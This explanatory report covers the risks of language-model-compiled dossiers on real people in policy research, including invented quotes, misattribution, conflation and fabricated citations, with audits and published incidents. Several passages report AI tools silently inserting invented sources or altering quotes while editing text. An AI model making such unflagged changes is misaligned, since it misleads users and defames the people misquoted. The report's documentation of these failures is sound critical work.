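# Risks of Dossiers on Real People Compiled by Language Models in Policy Research

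## What a machine-compiled dossier is and how it is made

A dossier is a profile of a named real person that somebody assembles from many sources to inform a decision or a text. Policy work depends on such profiles, though few offices call them dossiers. A think tank choosing a speaker wants to know what she has published and who funds her. Committee staff preparing for a hearing want a witness's earlier statements. An advocacy group sorts legislators into allies and opponents, and a consultant sells clients a stakeholder map, a chart of the people and organisations with influence over an issue.

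For years, junior researchers compiled dossiers on people with a search engine, a newspaper archive and a telephone. They can now ask a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words, and have several fluent pages in minutes. The subject of a dossier is the person it describes. The compiler is the researcher or organisation that has the model produce the dossier and then uses or circulates it. A claim is any checkable statement in the dossier. Some claims will be false, and the subject, a real person, will often never see them.

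### Who compiles them

The best-documented cases come from the US Congress. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), an aide describes a subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A congressman's press secretary asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for the news outlets in a town she did not know well, with reporters' names and contacts, and then started calling. Another aide exported years of text messages into Claude and had it build a database, in effect a set of dossiers, on every reporter he had dealt with, recording which pitches each one accepted and which exchanges went badly. A trainer of congressional staff told the Washington Examiner that staff also use models to pull the main points from witnesses' written testimony before a hearing.

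Campaigns and lobbyists also buy machine-compiled dossiers. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) lists RivalMind AI, a firm that automates the production of candidate dossiers. Civly, a startup profiled in Campaigns & Elections' *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, compiles property and criminal records, campaign finance data and social media histories. Quorum (2026), which makes software for government-affairs teams, now offers them a Meeting Prep Agent.

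There is less evidence about think tanks. On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session* (2026) reports that 84% of 295 respondents in 94 countries use AI tools, with research use at 75%. In a survey by APPAM (2026), an association of public policy researchers, more than 80% of 322 respondents said they use general-purpose AI assistants. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that policymakers use AI most often for background research on policies and issues. None of these figures separates profiles of people from other research, and *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), a study of British think tanks, found that analysts used the tools only in limited ways, for menial tasks and for publication. Machine-compiled dossiers do exist in policy work, but how common they are in think tanks is unknown.

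Machine-compiled dossiers are attractive because they can save hours of work. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a model-based system at reconstructing the career of a Luxembourg diplomat. The best human researcher needed seven hours or more, while the system took about 25 minutes. Each recovered 19 of the 24 facts on the final list.

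### What goes into one

A commercial profile gives a fair idea of the contents. One in FiscalNote's *Stakeholder Management Software* holds a biography, contact and social media details, committee assignments and organisational affiliations, and human editors write the biography. A dossier for policy research adds what the person has said and where she stands. Here is one line of each kind about Odile Farrowby, an energy economist who does not exist, at the equally imaginary Northmere Institute:

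- A quote: "A carbon border tax is a tariff with better manners," Farrowby told a parliamentary committee in March 2024.
- A publication: Farrowby co-wrote *Grid Pricing After Coal* (Northmere Institute, 2021).
- A position: Farrowby opposes public subsidies for new nuclear plants.
- A connection, meaning a claimed link between the subject and another person or organisation: Farrowby sits on the advisory board of Tarnbeck Cells, a battery maker.
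- A contact detail: her direct line at Northmere is extension 4417.

These lines look alike on the page but have to be checked differently. A reader can check the quote against a transcript, but no single document can confirm the position, because it condenses things Farrowby said on various occasions, perhaps with conditions attached. The extension may have been right last year and be out of date now.

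A dossier resembles a search result, a news story and an encyclopedia biography, but differs from each. A search result is a list of pages, and the reader still has to open them and judge whether they concern the same Odile Farrowby. In a dossier, a person or a program has already made that judgement, and the reader can no longer see where material from different pages was joined. A news story has a reporter and an editor who answer for it, and the reporter has normally called the subject. An encyclopedia biography is public, so the subject and thousands of strangers can correct it, but many people's entries are missing or incomplete. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026), a test of systems that research politicians' careers, points to systematic gaps in Wikipedia, particularly for officials outside the United States, and those gaps are one reason to commission a dossier.

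The most important distinction is between a dossier and a simulated persona. A persona is meant to generate sentences that the person never said or wrote, whereas a dossier records the person's actual statements. A newly generated sentence in quotation marks is therefore an error in a dossier, however well it captures the person's style. The Social Science Research Council notes that three US presidential campaigns offered voters chatbot avatars of their candidates in 2024. One congressional office has been exploring something similar, giving a model a lawmaker's past statements so that it can write in his voice.

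### Names for the errors

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates output that contradicts the text supplied to the model from output that contradicts its training data or reality. A dossier can contain both kinds of error, since a model can misstate what a source page says or accurately repeat a page that is itself wrong.

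Misattribution means assigning to the subject words, works, views, deeds or links that are not hers. If a colleague of Farrowby's made the remark about tariffs, the dossier has attributed a real quote to the wrong speaker. If nobody made the remark, the quote is a fabrication, which is a misattribution whose content is invented. Conflation means merging two people or organisations into one profile, usually because their names match or they appear in the same sources. If the opponent of nuclear subsidies is another Odile Farrowby, a dentist who sits on a town council, the dossier has conflated the two women.

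Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions under different names in *HAD*, a study of software that detects hallucinations. They call an invented person or concept a "fabricated entity" and an invented claim or quote about a real one a "fictional attribution." They classify confusion between individuals as "faulty inference." Their detector picked the right category 83% of the time overall, but it scored 27 out of 100 on faulty inference, often labeling text with that error as free of hallucinations.

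An existence check confirms that a cited source is real, so it exposes a fabricated report as soon as someone looks for it. It does not catch the dentist's letter to the local paper, because that letter is real.

### Memory and retrieval

A model can write about Farrowby in two ways. Without a search tool, it relies on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted to fit an enormous body of text. These may be enough for a famous senator. When the training text barely mentions someone, the model has little to predict from but can still write a confident paragraph. With retrieval, the system fetches documents for the model to write from. POPVOX's primer for legislative staff, *Understanding AI-Powered Deep Research Tools*, distinguishes a standard prompt, which draws on the model's existing knowledge and returns an answer in seconds, from a "deep research" tool, which searches current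 sources for 10 to 20 minutes and compares them.

Zhu and colleagues had language models write biographies of a sample of political elites. Without web access, the models did poorly on both precision, the share of a biography's claims that the evidence supports, and recall, the share of supportable claims that the biography includes. With web search and a careful procedure, precision was much higher, at about 0.90.

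One unsupported claim in ten is still a lot in a profile of a real person, and the true rate could be higher or lower. The sample consisted of ministers, governors and members of Congress, who have more public information about them than the average policy analyst. Another model checked the claims, and human auditors who rechecked claims about 18 of the officials agreed with it 88% of the time. A stronger model did not obviously help. When the team reran the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recall was 12.6 percentage points higher than with the cheaper model they had started with, but precision was 7.9 points lower. Some of the drop in precision may be an artefact if GPT-5.5 found true facts that were missing from the reference list.

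Retrieval helps because the model can copy from relevant text instead of guessing, but it doesn't help when that text is wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that Google's AI Overview once presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. This kind of error is worse in a dossier, where it can misrepresent a real person. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute and listed real experts without their agreement. A system that accurately copied the institute's staff page would give those experts a false connection to it, supported by a working citation.

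One answer is to restrict the search. American Bridge 21st Century (2026), a Democratic group that publishes research books on 37 Republican candidates, warns that ordinary chatbots "hallucinate, misunderstand context", and connects chatbots to its own files instead. This should reduce the number of stray pages, but any mistake or slant in the files will pass into the output. The group gives no measurement of how often the output is correct.

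### From request to finished page

A dossier starts with a request to the model, and a badly written request can do a lot of damage. The clearest published example comes from outside policy. More than 1,300 people applied to speak at the 2025 World Science Fiction Convention, and Seattle Worldcon 2025's *Statement From Worldcon Chair* explains that searching for a single applicant by hand could take 10 to 30 minutes, so volunteers used a ChatGPT script. Seattle Worldcon 2025's *May 6th Statement From Chair and Program Division Head* later published the whole prompt, which told the model to "evaluate each person for scandals". The volunteers supplied names without any details of the applicants' own work, so the request gave the model little to identify each person by and steered it towards finding scandals. One reader who tried the prompt on their own name reported that the result listed two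 awards they had never won and none of the ones they had. This is a single anecdote, but it is plausible, since many people share a name.

Zhu and colleagues instead identify the subject before any search by full name, birth year, nationality and known offices, and they keep a list of aliases and alternative spellings.

Models carry out the search in a loop, playing two roles. A Supervisor keeps a running summary and a list of gaps, and hands out one assignment at a time. A Searcher runs the queries, opens promising pages and archives useful passages with their addresses. With Grok-4.1-Fast, the cheap model that the team relied on most, each official took about ten queries, which returned some 160 results, and the system kept around 22 pages. Failures at this stage are usually omissions. In the Luxembourg case, the system never found the diplomat's posts in a youth party in 1978 and 1982,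 and neither did the best human. In Zhu's tests on 400 politicians, the systems also missed facts much more often than they invented them, and most did worse on people outside the United States. Missing facts are less alarming than invented ones, but a reader who sees no board seats in a dossier is likely to conclude that there are none.

Next the system has to decide which pages are about the right person. A search for Christos Panagopoulos, Greece's ambassador to Washington from 2012 to 2016, prominently turns up a condensed-matter physicist of the same name. Over 20 rounds of searching, Zhu and colleagues' system used the diplomat's middle initial, birthplace, law degree and career dates to sort 245 results, and kept 25 sources, none of them about the physicist. The system needed those details to tell the two men apart. The Worldcon script had little beyond a name and a general description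 of the field, and one commenter pointed out that at least three published authors shared their name. When this step fails, the system conflates different people, and every later step would treat, for example, the physicist's papers as the ambassador's.

The system then turns pages into claims. Sources may disagree. Those on the Luxembourg diplomat conflict over whether he studied at Freiburg or Bonn, so the accurate entry is "unresolved". More text does not necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues gave the same models either the full retrieved documents, about 300,000 tokens (word fragments) per person, or only the archived passages, about 30,000. The shorter input produced biographies that scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall, apparently because the models missed relevant facts in the longer text.

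The model can also distort its sources by smoothing over details when it writes the dossier. "Spoke at a workshop that Tarnbeck Cells sponsored" becomes "has worked with Tarnbeck Cells", and a conditional view loses its condition. Zhu and colleagues' system instructs the model that produces the final record to add no new facts and to keep overlapping jobs separate. Even so, the diplomat's entry labeled him "Loyalist", as though that were a party office. No source gave him such a post, and the label was an interpretation that no person had made.

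The last step is adding citations. A system that archives passages as it goes can tie each claim to the text behind it. One that writes first and looks for links afterwards can easily attach a real page that has nothing to do with the claim. The existence check, which confirms that a cited page is real, therefore has to be followed by a support check, which confirms that the page backs the claim about the right person. In Zhu and colleagues' design, no second reader checks the finished record before it leaves the system. The Worldcon team did have people open the links before deciding anything. After that review, the team ruled out fewer than five panelists, and it scrapped the results before any of them had received a refusal. A reviewer who opens the links can clear a panelist whom ChatGPT has confused with somebody else, but has no way of noticing what ChatGPT left out.

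## Quotes the person never said

Readers take words in quotation marks to be the person's own. If a dossier invents a quote in which Odile Farrowby calls a carbon border tax "a tariff with better manners", a committee member may read it back to her at a hearing, and she will have to publicly deny saying it. Not everyone will believe her, because it sounds like something she would say.

### Kinds of misquotation

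The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC classify these errors in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Their standard for a direct quote is strict: the exact words, in the same order, from the right speaker. Suppose the transcript of Farrowby's hearing does contain the line "A carbon border tax is a tariff with better manners." A dossier can still go wrong in several ways:

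- Altered words: the dossier has her call the tax "a tariff with nicer manners". A search for part of the line will turn up the original.
- A paraphrase in quotation marks: "Border taxes are a politer form of protectionism." The idea is roughly hers, but no search for the sentence will find it.
- An invented sentence: "Every year without a border tax costs us a steelworks." She said nothing of the kind.
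- Real words from the wrong speaker: the committee's chair made the remark about manners, and the dossier gives it to Farrowby.
- Real words without their context: Farrowby did say it, but she was summarising an opponent's view before rejecting it.

Journalists found most of these misquotations while checking chatbots' answers about the news for the EBU and BBC. Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, head of the trade union Unite, on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, her words were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Gemini described Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", in quotation marks, but the phrase wasn't on the page it cited. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, one of Volodymyr Zelensky's ministers, to Zelensky himself, although the cited page named her as the speaker. A poor description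 of the speaker can also mislead. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

The strict standard needs some adjustment, because even an honest translation cannot meet it. If Farrowby gave her evidence in Portuguese, a translator chose every English word quoted in the dossier, and another good translator would have chosen differently. A translated quote is accurate if it keeps the meaning and the dossier marks it as a translation, preferably with the original beside it. A quote translated out of its original language and back again is a harder case. If a Lisbon newspaper translates Farrowby's English into Portuguese and a model translates the article into English, the dossier ends up putting quotation marks around wording she never used.

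Tidied quotes cause less trouble than invented ones. Official reports of parliamentary debates usually leave out stumbles and repetitions, so a quote can match the official report and differ from the recording. That is fine if the dossier cites the record it follows. Removing a hedge is not fine, because it alters the quote even if the speaker said every remaining word. For example, "I wouldn't, well, probably wouldn't subsidise it yet" might become "I wouldn't subsidise it".

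Ellipses need the same test, because they show that words are missing but not which ones. "I would oppose subsidies … for new nuclear plants" is a fair cut if the missing words were "as I told this committee last year", but not if they were "unless the state takes a share of the profits". A search for either half of the quotation will find the real sentence, so a hurried checker may well pass the misleading cut. The test in US defamation law is only whether a change materially altered the meaning, and a researcher who adopts it will let through a lot of wording that the subject never used.

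### Why models misquote

A person who misquotes someone has usually copied a source badly, whereas a language model ordinarily predicts likely words rather than copying from a source. An opening quotation mark makes a lively sentence that suits the speaker more likely, because such sentences tend to follow quotation marks in newspapers and reports, but it doesn't make the model look up what the person said.

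Models can recite famous speeches, but when asked to quote what an energy economist said once before a committee, they will most likely produce something an energy economist might plausibly say. In *The Risk of AI*, the trade newsletter What's New in Publishing notes that a model will produce an expert's comment on a topic if the request merely implies that the expert might comment on it.

Retrieval gives the model the transcript, which makes it far more likely to quote the real words but doesn't guarantee that it will. The system in *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) does guarantee exact wording, because it answers researchers' questions only with passages copied verbatim from the papers it searches. It can still miss relevant passages or pick irrelevant ones. In the team's own test, the best version scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of relevant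 text it selected with the share of selected text that was relevant. The strongest language model the team tried for selecting passages scored 48.7. A dossier tool built this way would eliminate altered and invented wording if its sources were accurate, but it would do little about missing context.

Other false quotes begin as summaries. Suppose a model condenses a long transcript into a paragraph that includes the sentence "Farrowby sees border taxes as tariffs in politer form." Somebody then asks for a profile with key quotes. The model now has only the paragraph, which doesn't show which words are hers, so it may put the sentence in quotation marks. A colleague who opens the profile a year later finds a quote with a speaker and a date, and has good reason to believe it came from the transcript.

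The EBU and BBC found that ChatGPT had misquoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who reviewed the answer thought ChatGPT had probably got the phrase from them. *AI in journalism*, a running list of mishaps (Tobitt, 2026), records a worse case, in which The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quote from him.

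### How often chatbots misquote in answers about the news

The BBC published the first sizeable audit in February 2025. It opened its website to four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity), asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject reviewed the answers. According to Nieman Lab, 19% of answers introduced factual errors. That percentage covers only the answers that cited BBC content, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

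The second audit, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was much larger. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants a common set of 30 questions in 14 languages, and told each assistant to use their broadcaster's reporting. They rated each answer on accuracy, quotes, sourcing and other criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues (ones that could materially mislead a reader).

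| | BBC, February 2025 | EBU and BBC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistants answered | December 2024 | Late May and early June 2025 |
| Answers reviewed | 362 | 2,709 |
| Answers with a significant issue of any kind | 51% | 45% |
| Quotes | 13% of the quotes taken from BBC articles were altered or not in the article | 12% of the 1,053 answers containing quotes had significant problems with them |

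The BBC's 13% and the EBU's 12% don't show a trend because they measure different things. The BBC counted quotes, while the EBU counted answers, which may each contain several quotes, and left out errors its reviewers considered minor.

The rate also varied widely between assistants. Gemini had significant quote problems in 20% of the answers in which it quoted anyone, while Copilot, which quoted least, had them in 4%. The average implies a combined rate of roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

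Sourcing was worse than quoting. Reviewers found significant sourcing problems in 31% of all answers, such as a cited page that did not support the claim, a false attribution, or no source at all. Gemini accounts for much of this, with problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. In a dossier, bad sourcing does almost as much harm as a bad quote. If the link beside Farrowby's quote leads to a page that doesn't contain it, the quote may be genuine, but the compiler has to search for its source from scratch.

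Both audits are now old. The second tested ChatGPT on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Among the answers the BBC assessed, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the rounds, even though the second round used free products and the first mostly used paid ones. The second BBC sample was small, at 237 answers. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). There appears to be no 2026 repeat, so the 12% is the latest audited figure for quotes. It probably overstates the error rate of the best current systems, by an unknown amount.

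The closest thing to a 2026 update covers facts rather than quotes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and four of the six passed 90%. On one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the chatbots had to write the answers themselves. Some questions depended on exactly what somebody had said, but picking the right quote from five is much easier than reproducing it, and the study did not score quotes that the chatbots wrote.

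### One person's words over many years

An audit of chatbots' answers about the news is an easier test than writing a dossier. The stories are recent and widely covered, and search tools can easily index the BBC's site. Farrowby's remarks may be in the minutes of a 2014 workshop, a podcast with no transcript and a paywalled regional paper. Suzgun and colleagues traced 71.5% of errors to retrieval, either because the chatbot found nothing useful or because it found a different source with different details. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the failures often involved village-level incidents or statements by people whom English-language media rarely cover. When a chatbot lacked the article containing a speaker's claim, it sometimes pieced together an answer from general knowledge of the subject, and a model writing a dossier on a little-known analyst is prone to the same error.

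Dates also matter more in a dossier. A news question usually has one current answer, whereas Farrowby may have supported nuclear subsidies in 2012 and opposed them in 2022, and both quotes can be genuine. Press Gazette reported that Deborah Turness, then the head of BBC News, complained after the first audit that assistants do not distinguish current from archive material. In that audit, ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office after both had left. In the second, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. An accurate 2012 quote can mislead in the same way if its date is missing, and a reviewer who only compares the quote with the cited page would not notice the problem.

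A request can also introduce a falsehood. Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about real news events but slightly changed a fact in each question. Accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions to between 19% and 70% on the altered ones, and the most susceptible chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. People compiling dossiers write such requests by accident. For example, "What did Farrowby say when she resigned from the energy commission?" could prompt an invented quote if she never resigned.

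Researchers who use language models to analyse interviews have a task closer to compiling a dossier, because they give the model the documents and ask for quotes from them. The results conflict. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* compared Microsoft's Copilot with human researchers who had analysed the same material in earlier studies, and reports that over half of Copilot's quotes were modified or fabricated, while the humans' were typically correct. "Modified" means that the words changed but the message didn't, so the figure combines harmless slips with inventions. In *Correction*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) later replaced the supplementary tables that list the quotes, which is a reason to treat the exact share with some care.

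*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) found the opposite. Its author had a model analyse interviews that appear to be among those Copilot had handled badly, and it returned 273 labelled themes, each with a quote. He checked 21 of the quotes and found them all word for word in the data. That is encouraging, but with so few quotes checked, the true error rate could still be as high as 13% or so. Accuracy probably depends heavily on the model and on how carefully the user sets the task. The result also shows that misquotation is avoidable when the documents are at hand.

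A dossier can quote a person accurately and still misrepresent what they meant. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of interviews about health services, a model picked out the same quotes as a human researcher but often read too much into them. A model making the same error in a dossier would put Farrowby's exact words about one badly drafted subsidy under the heading "Opposes nuclear power".

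### Misquotations that reached print

The best-known case is Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. It had been out for five days in May 2026 when Ben Mullin, a reporter at The New York Times, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quote from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later the story was on the paper's front page. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotes that did not hold up, including one attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it.

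Rosenbaum disclosed in the book's acknowledgments that he had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools*, an incident record with an AI-generated summary, names the tools as ChatGPT and Claude and describes the quotes as a mixture of fabricated and misattributed ones. The book went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes, and has over 400 citations.

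The crude errors were easy to catch: web addresses that led nowhere, false identifiers for academic papers, and quotes with no source. The errors that got through read well. Rosenbaum's explanation is that the software also "fixed" some quotes while helping with the text. If so, some quotes may have been correct in an early draft and wrong in a later one, and checking them only at the start would not have caught the change. Policy offices run the same risk whenever somebody checks a profile and then asks a model to shorten it to one page.

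For the new edition, Rosenbaum replaced the Swisher quote with a real one and texted her to confirm it. His published account of the affair also quotes ChatGPT. He asked it to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply in quotation marks, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT did produce those words, but they aren't evidence of OpenAI's position. A model compiling a dossier on the company could easily record them as an official statement.

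Peter Vandermeersch's case is closer to everyday policy writing because it began with summaries of reports. Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis, which then made him a fellow in journalism and society. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes in 15 of 53 posts from Vandermeersch's Substack newsletter. One post discussed an issue on the future of journalism from the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, and quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. Van den Bos could not find the quotes anywhere.

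One of the eight describes this in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). The writer spent some time searching for an occasion on which they might have said something about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI Overview pointed to another person's speech, which quoted the writer on a different subject. After searching, even the supposed speaker could say only that, as far as they could tell, they had not said it.

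Vandermeersch apologised and was suspended. He explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and "wrongly put words into people's mouths" where he should have paraphrased. The CJR writer objects that nobody can paraphrase a statement that does not exist. If the summaries already contained invented statements, Vandermeersch may have described his working method accurately but been wrong to think he could have paraphrased them. Paraphrases would have misrepresented the eight people just as badly, and the missing quotation marks would have made the error harder to catch.

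Ars Technica, a technology news site, retracted an article in February 2026 after its editors found that an AI tool had generated several of the quotes in it. What's New in Publishing identifies the tool as one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the misquoted person as Scott Shambaugh. Ken Fisher, the editor in chief, apologised to Shambaugh and to readers, and called the incident "a serious failure of our standards". The site already had a written policy against such use of AI.

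Readers caught all of these errors because the text was public and they had a reason to check it. A dossier in a shared folder has few such readers, and its subject is rarely one of them.

### When an invented quote acquires a source

The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, ran an AI-assisted story about a fake video of Donald Trump and Barack Obama being arrested. The story included a false quote from Nina Jankowicz, who studies disinformation. According to What's New in Publishing, search engines indexed the story, aggregators copied it, and versions of the quote later appeared in language models' answers.

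A compiler who then asks for Jankowicz's views on political deepfakes may get the quote with a working link to a real newspaper. The link passes a check that the source exists and the simplest check that it supports the quote, because the page does contain the words under her name. The copies make the error harder to notice, since three sites with the same sentence look like three sources. To catch it, the compiler would have to trace the quote to an interview, a recording or something Jankowicz wrote, or ask her.

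It is hard to say how many such quotes are already online. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran detection software over long quotes in some 30,000 articles. The software flagged at least one quote as AI-written in 23.9% of the articles it had also judged to involve AI, compared with 3.4% of those it judged human. A flagged quote is not necessarily false. Detectors make mistakes, and a press office may have drafted the statement with a chatbot before the speaker approved it, in which case the words are properly the speaker's. But a compiler who finds such a quote in a local paper cannot tell an approved statement from an invented one by reading it.

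## Publications the person never wrote

Every entry in a dossier's publication list is a claim about the subject, though the list can look like the safest part because anyone can look up a title. If a dossier lists "Farrowby, O. (2019), *Border Taxes and the Steel Trade*", its readers will believe that Odile Farrowby studied the steel trade and published a conclusion about it. If the paper doesn't exist, she may have to defend it anyway.

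In 2026, an editorial in the Journal of Further and Higher Education cited a 2025 article about self-censorship in universities, attributed to John Skrentny, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. According to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, he had not written it and had never submitted anything to the journal that supposedly published it. The editorial also cited a nonexistent paper on academic freedom, attributed to Brendan Cantwell, who researches higher education at Michigan State University. Both subjects are politically contentious in the United States, so a reader could easily infer a stance from either title.

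At least nine of the 31 references in an editorial cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The journal's two editors and its deputy editor wrote the editorial. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it on 12 November after their answers did not resolve its concerns.

### Invented works, wrong authors and unsupported claims

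*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details, such as the wrong authors. A dossier can also cite a real work by the right person for something it doesn't contain. With Farrowby, the errors would look like this:

- Invented work: nobody ever wrote *Border Taxes and the Steel Trade*.
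- Wrong author: the dossier lists *Small Reactors, Large Bills* as hers. The report is real, but a colleague at Northmere wrote it.
- Unsupported claim: the dossier cites *Grid Pricing After Coal*, which she did co-write, as evidence that she wants to nationalise the grid. The book never mentions nationalisation.

An existence check catches only the first of these, and a support check is needed for the others.

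Invented references often contain real parts, which makes them harder to spot. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, calls these "chimeric" and gives several examples from survey papers about language models. One reference credits Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen with "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" in the journal Patterns. The paper it resembles has a different title, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, and lists Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others as authors. So the reference credits Schramowski with a paper that doesn't exist and replaces two real co-authors with people who may not exist either. Another reference has the correct identifier for a well-known paper by Madaan and colleagues but an invented list of authors. A reader who follows the identifier will find a real paper on the right subject and may not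 check the names.

### What the auditors checked

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, started looking into false references after one nearly appeared in one of his own articles. According to Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, he had used an AI tool to polish the article, and the tool silently inserted an invented source. Topaz missed it when he checked the references, but the journal noticed.

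In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Of the references in these papers, 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to articles in a large US medical database. Software compared the title in each of these references with the title on record under that number. The researchers filtered out mismatches caused by formatting, partly with a language model, and searched four databases for the remaining titles. They classed 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Three reviewers rechecked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, but that test could not measure how many fabrications the system had missed.

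About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team did not try to establish where each reference came from, and paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate misconduct probably account for some of them. Reviews, which summarise earlier research, had about 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles. Topaz described the worst single case to a Chinese reporter (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*). It was a 2025 paper in a cancer journal, and 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated and carried the names of real experts in the field.

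Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and searched for each title in large databases. Some real references never match because of typos or obscure sources, so they counted as hallucinated only the increase in the unmatched share over its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections in 2025. SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences, is the closest of the four to policy research and had by far the highest rate.

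Several audits have found hallucinated citations in papers at computer science conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported more than 50 in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), final checks at ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one hallucinated citation in nearly 300, half of them from the most recent conference.

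An audit can also be badly wrong. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be matched to any publication. In November İlter revised the figure to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012 that could be checked. The first program extracted references from PDF files, and it often picked up stray text along with an identifier and then treated the broken identifier as invented. İlter traced 731 of the supposed fabrications to the papers' source files and found that none was fabricated. The program had also failed to read any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

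Ready-made checking tools have similar trouble. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 71 sound and 33 with problems. The most sensitive tool missed only one of the 33 but flagged 36 of the sound references. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the unedited output of AI systems, which is closer to a first draft of a dossier than published work is. The researchers tested the links that ten search-equipped models and research agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Hallucination rates ranged from 3% to 13%. Google's research agent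 had the highest rate, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. The agents date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

### Percentages of citations and percentages of documents

| Source | Material | Unit of count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
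| Zhao and colleagues | Preprints and biomedical papers | References | 0.21% to 1.91% (August 2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three conferences, 2024 and 2025 | Papers with at least one hallucinated citation | Nearly 300 |
| İlter | 50 survey papers | References | 0.14% |
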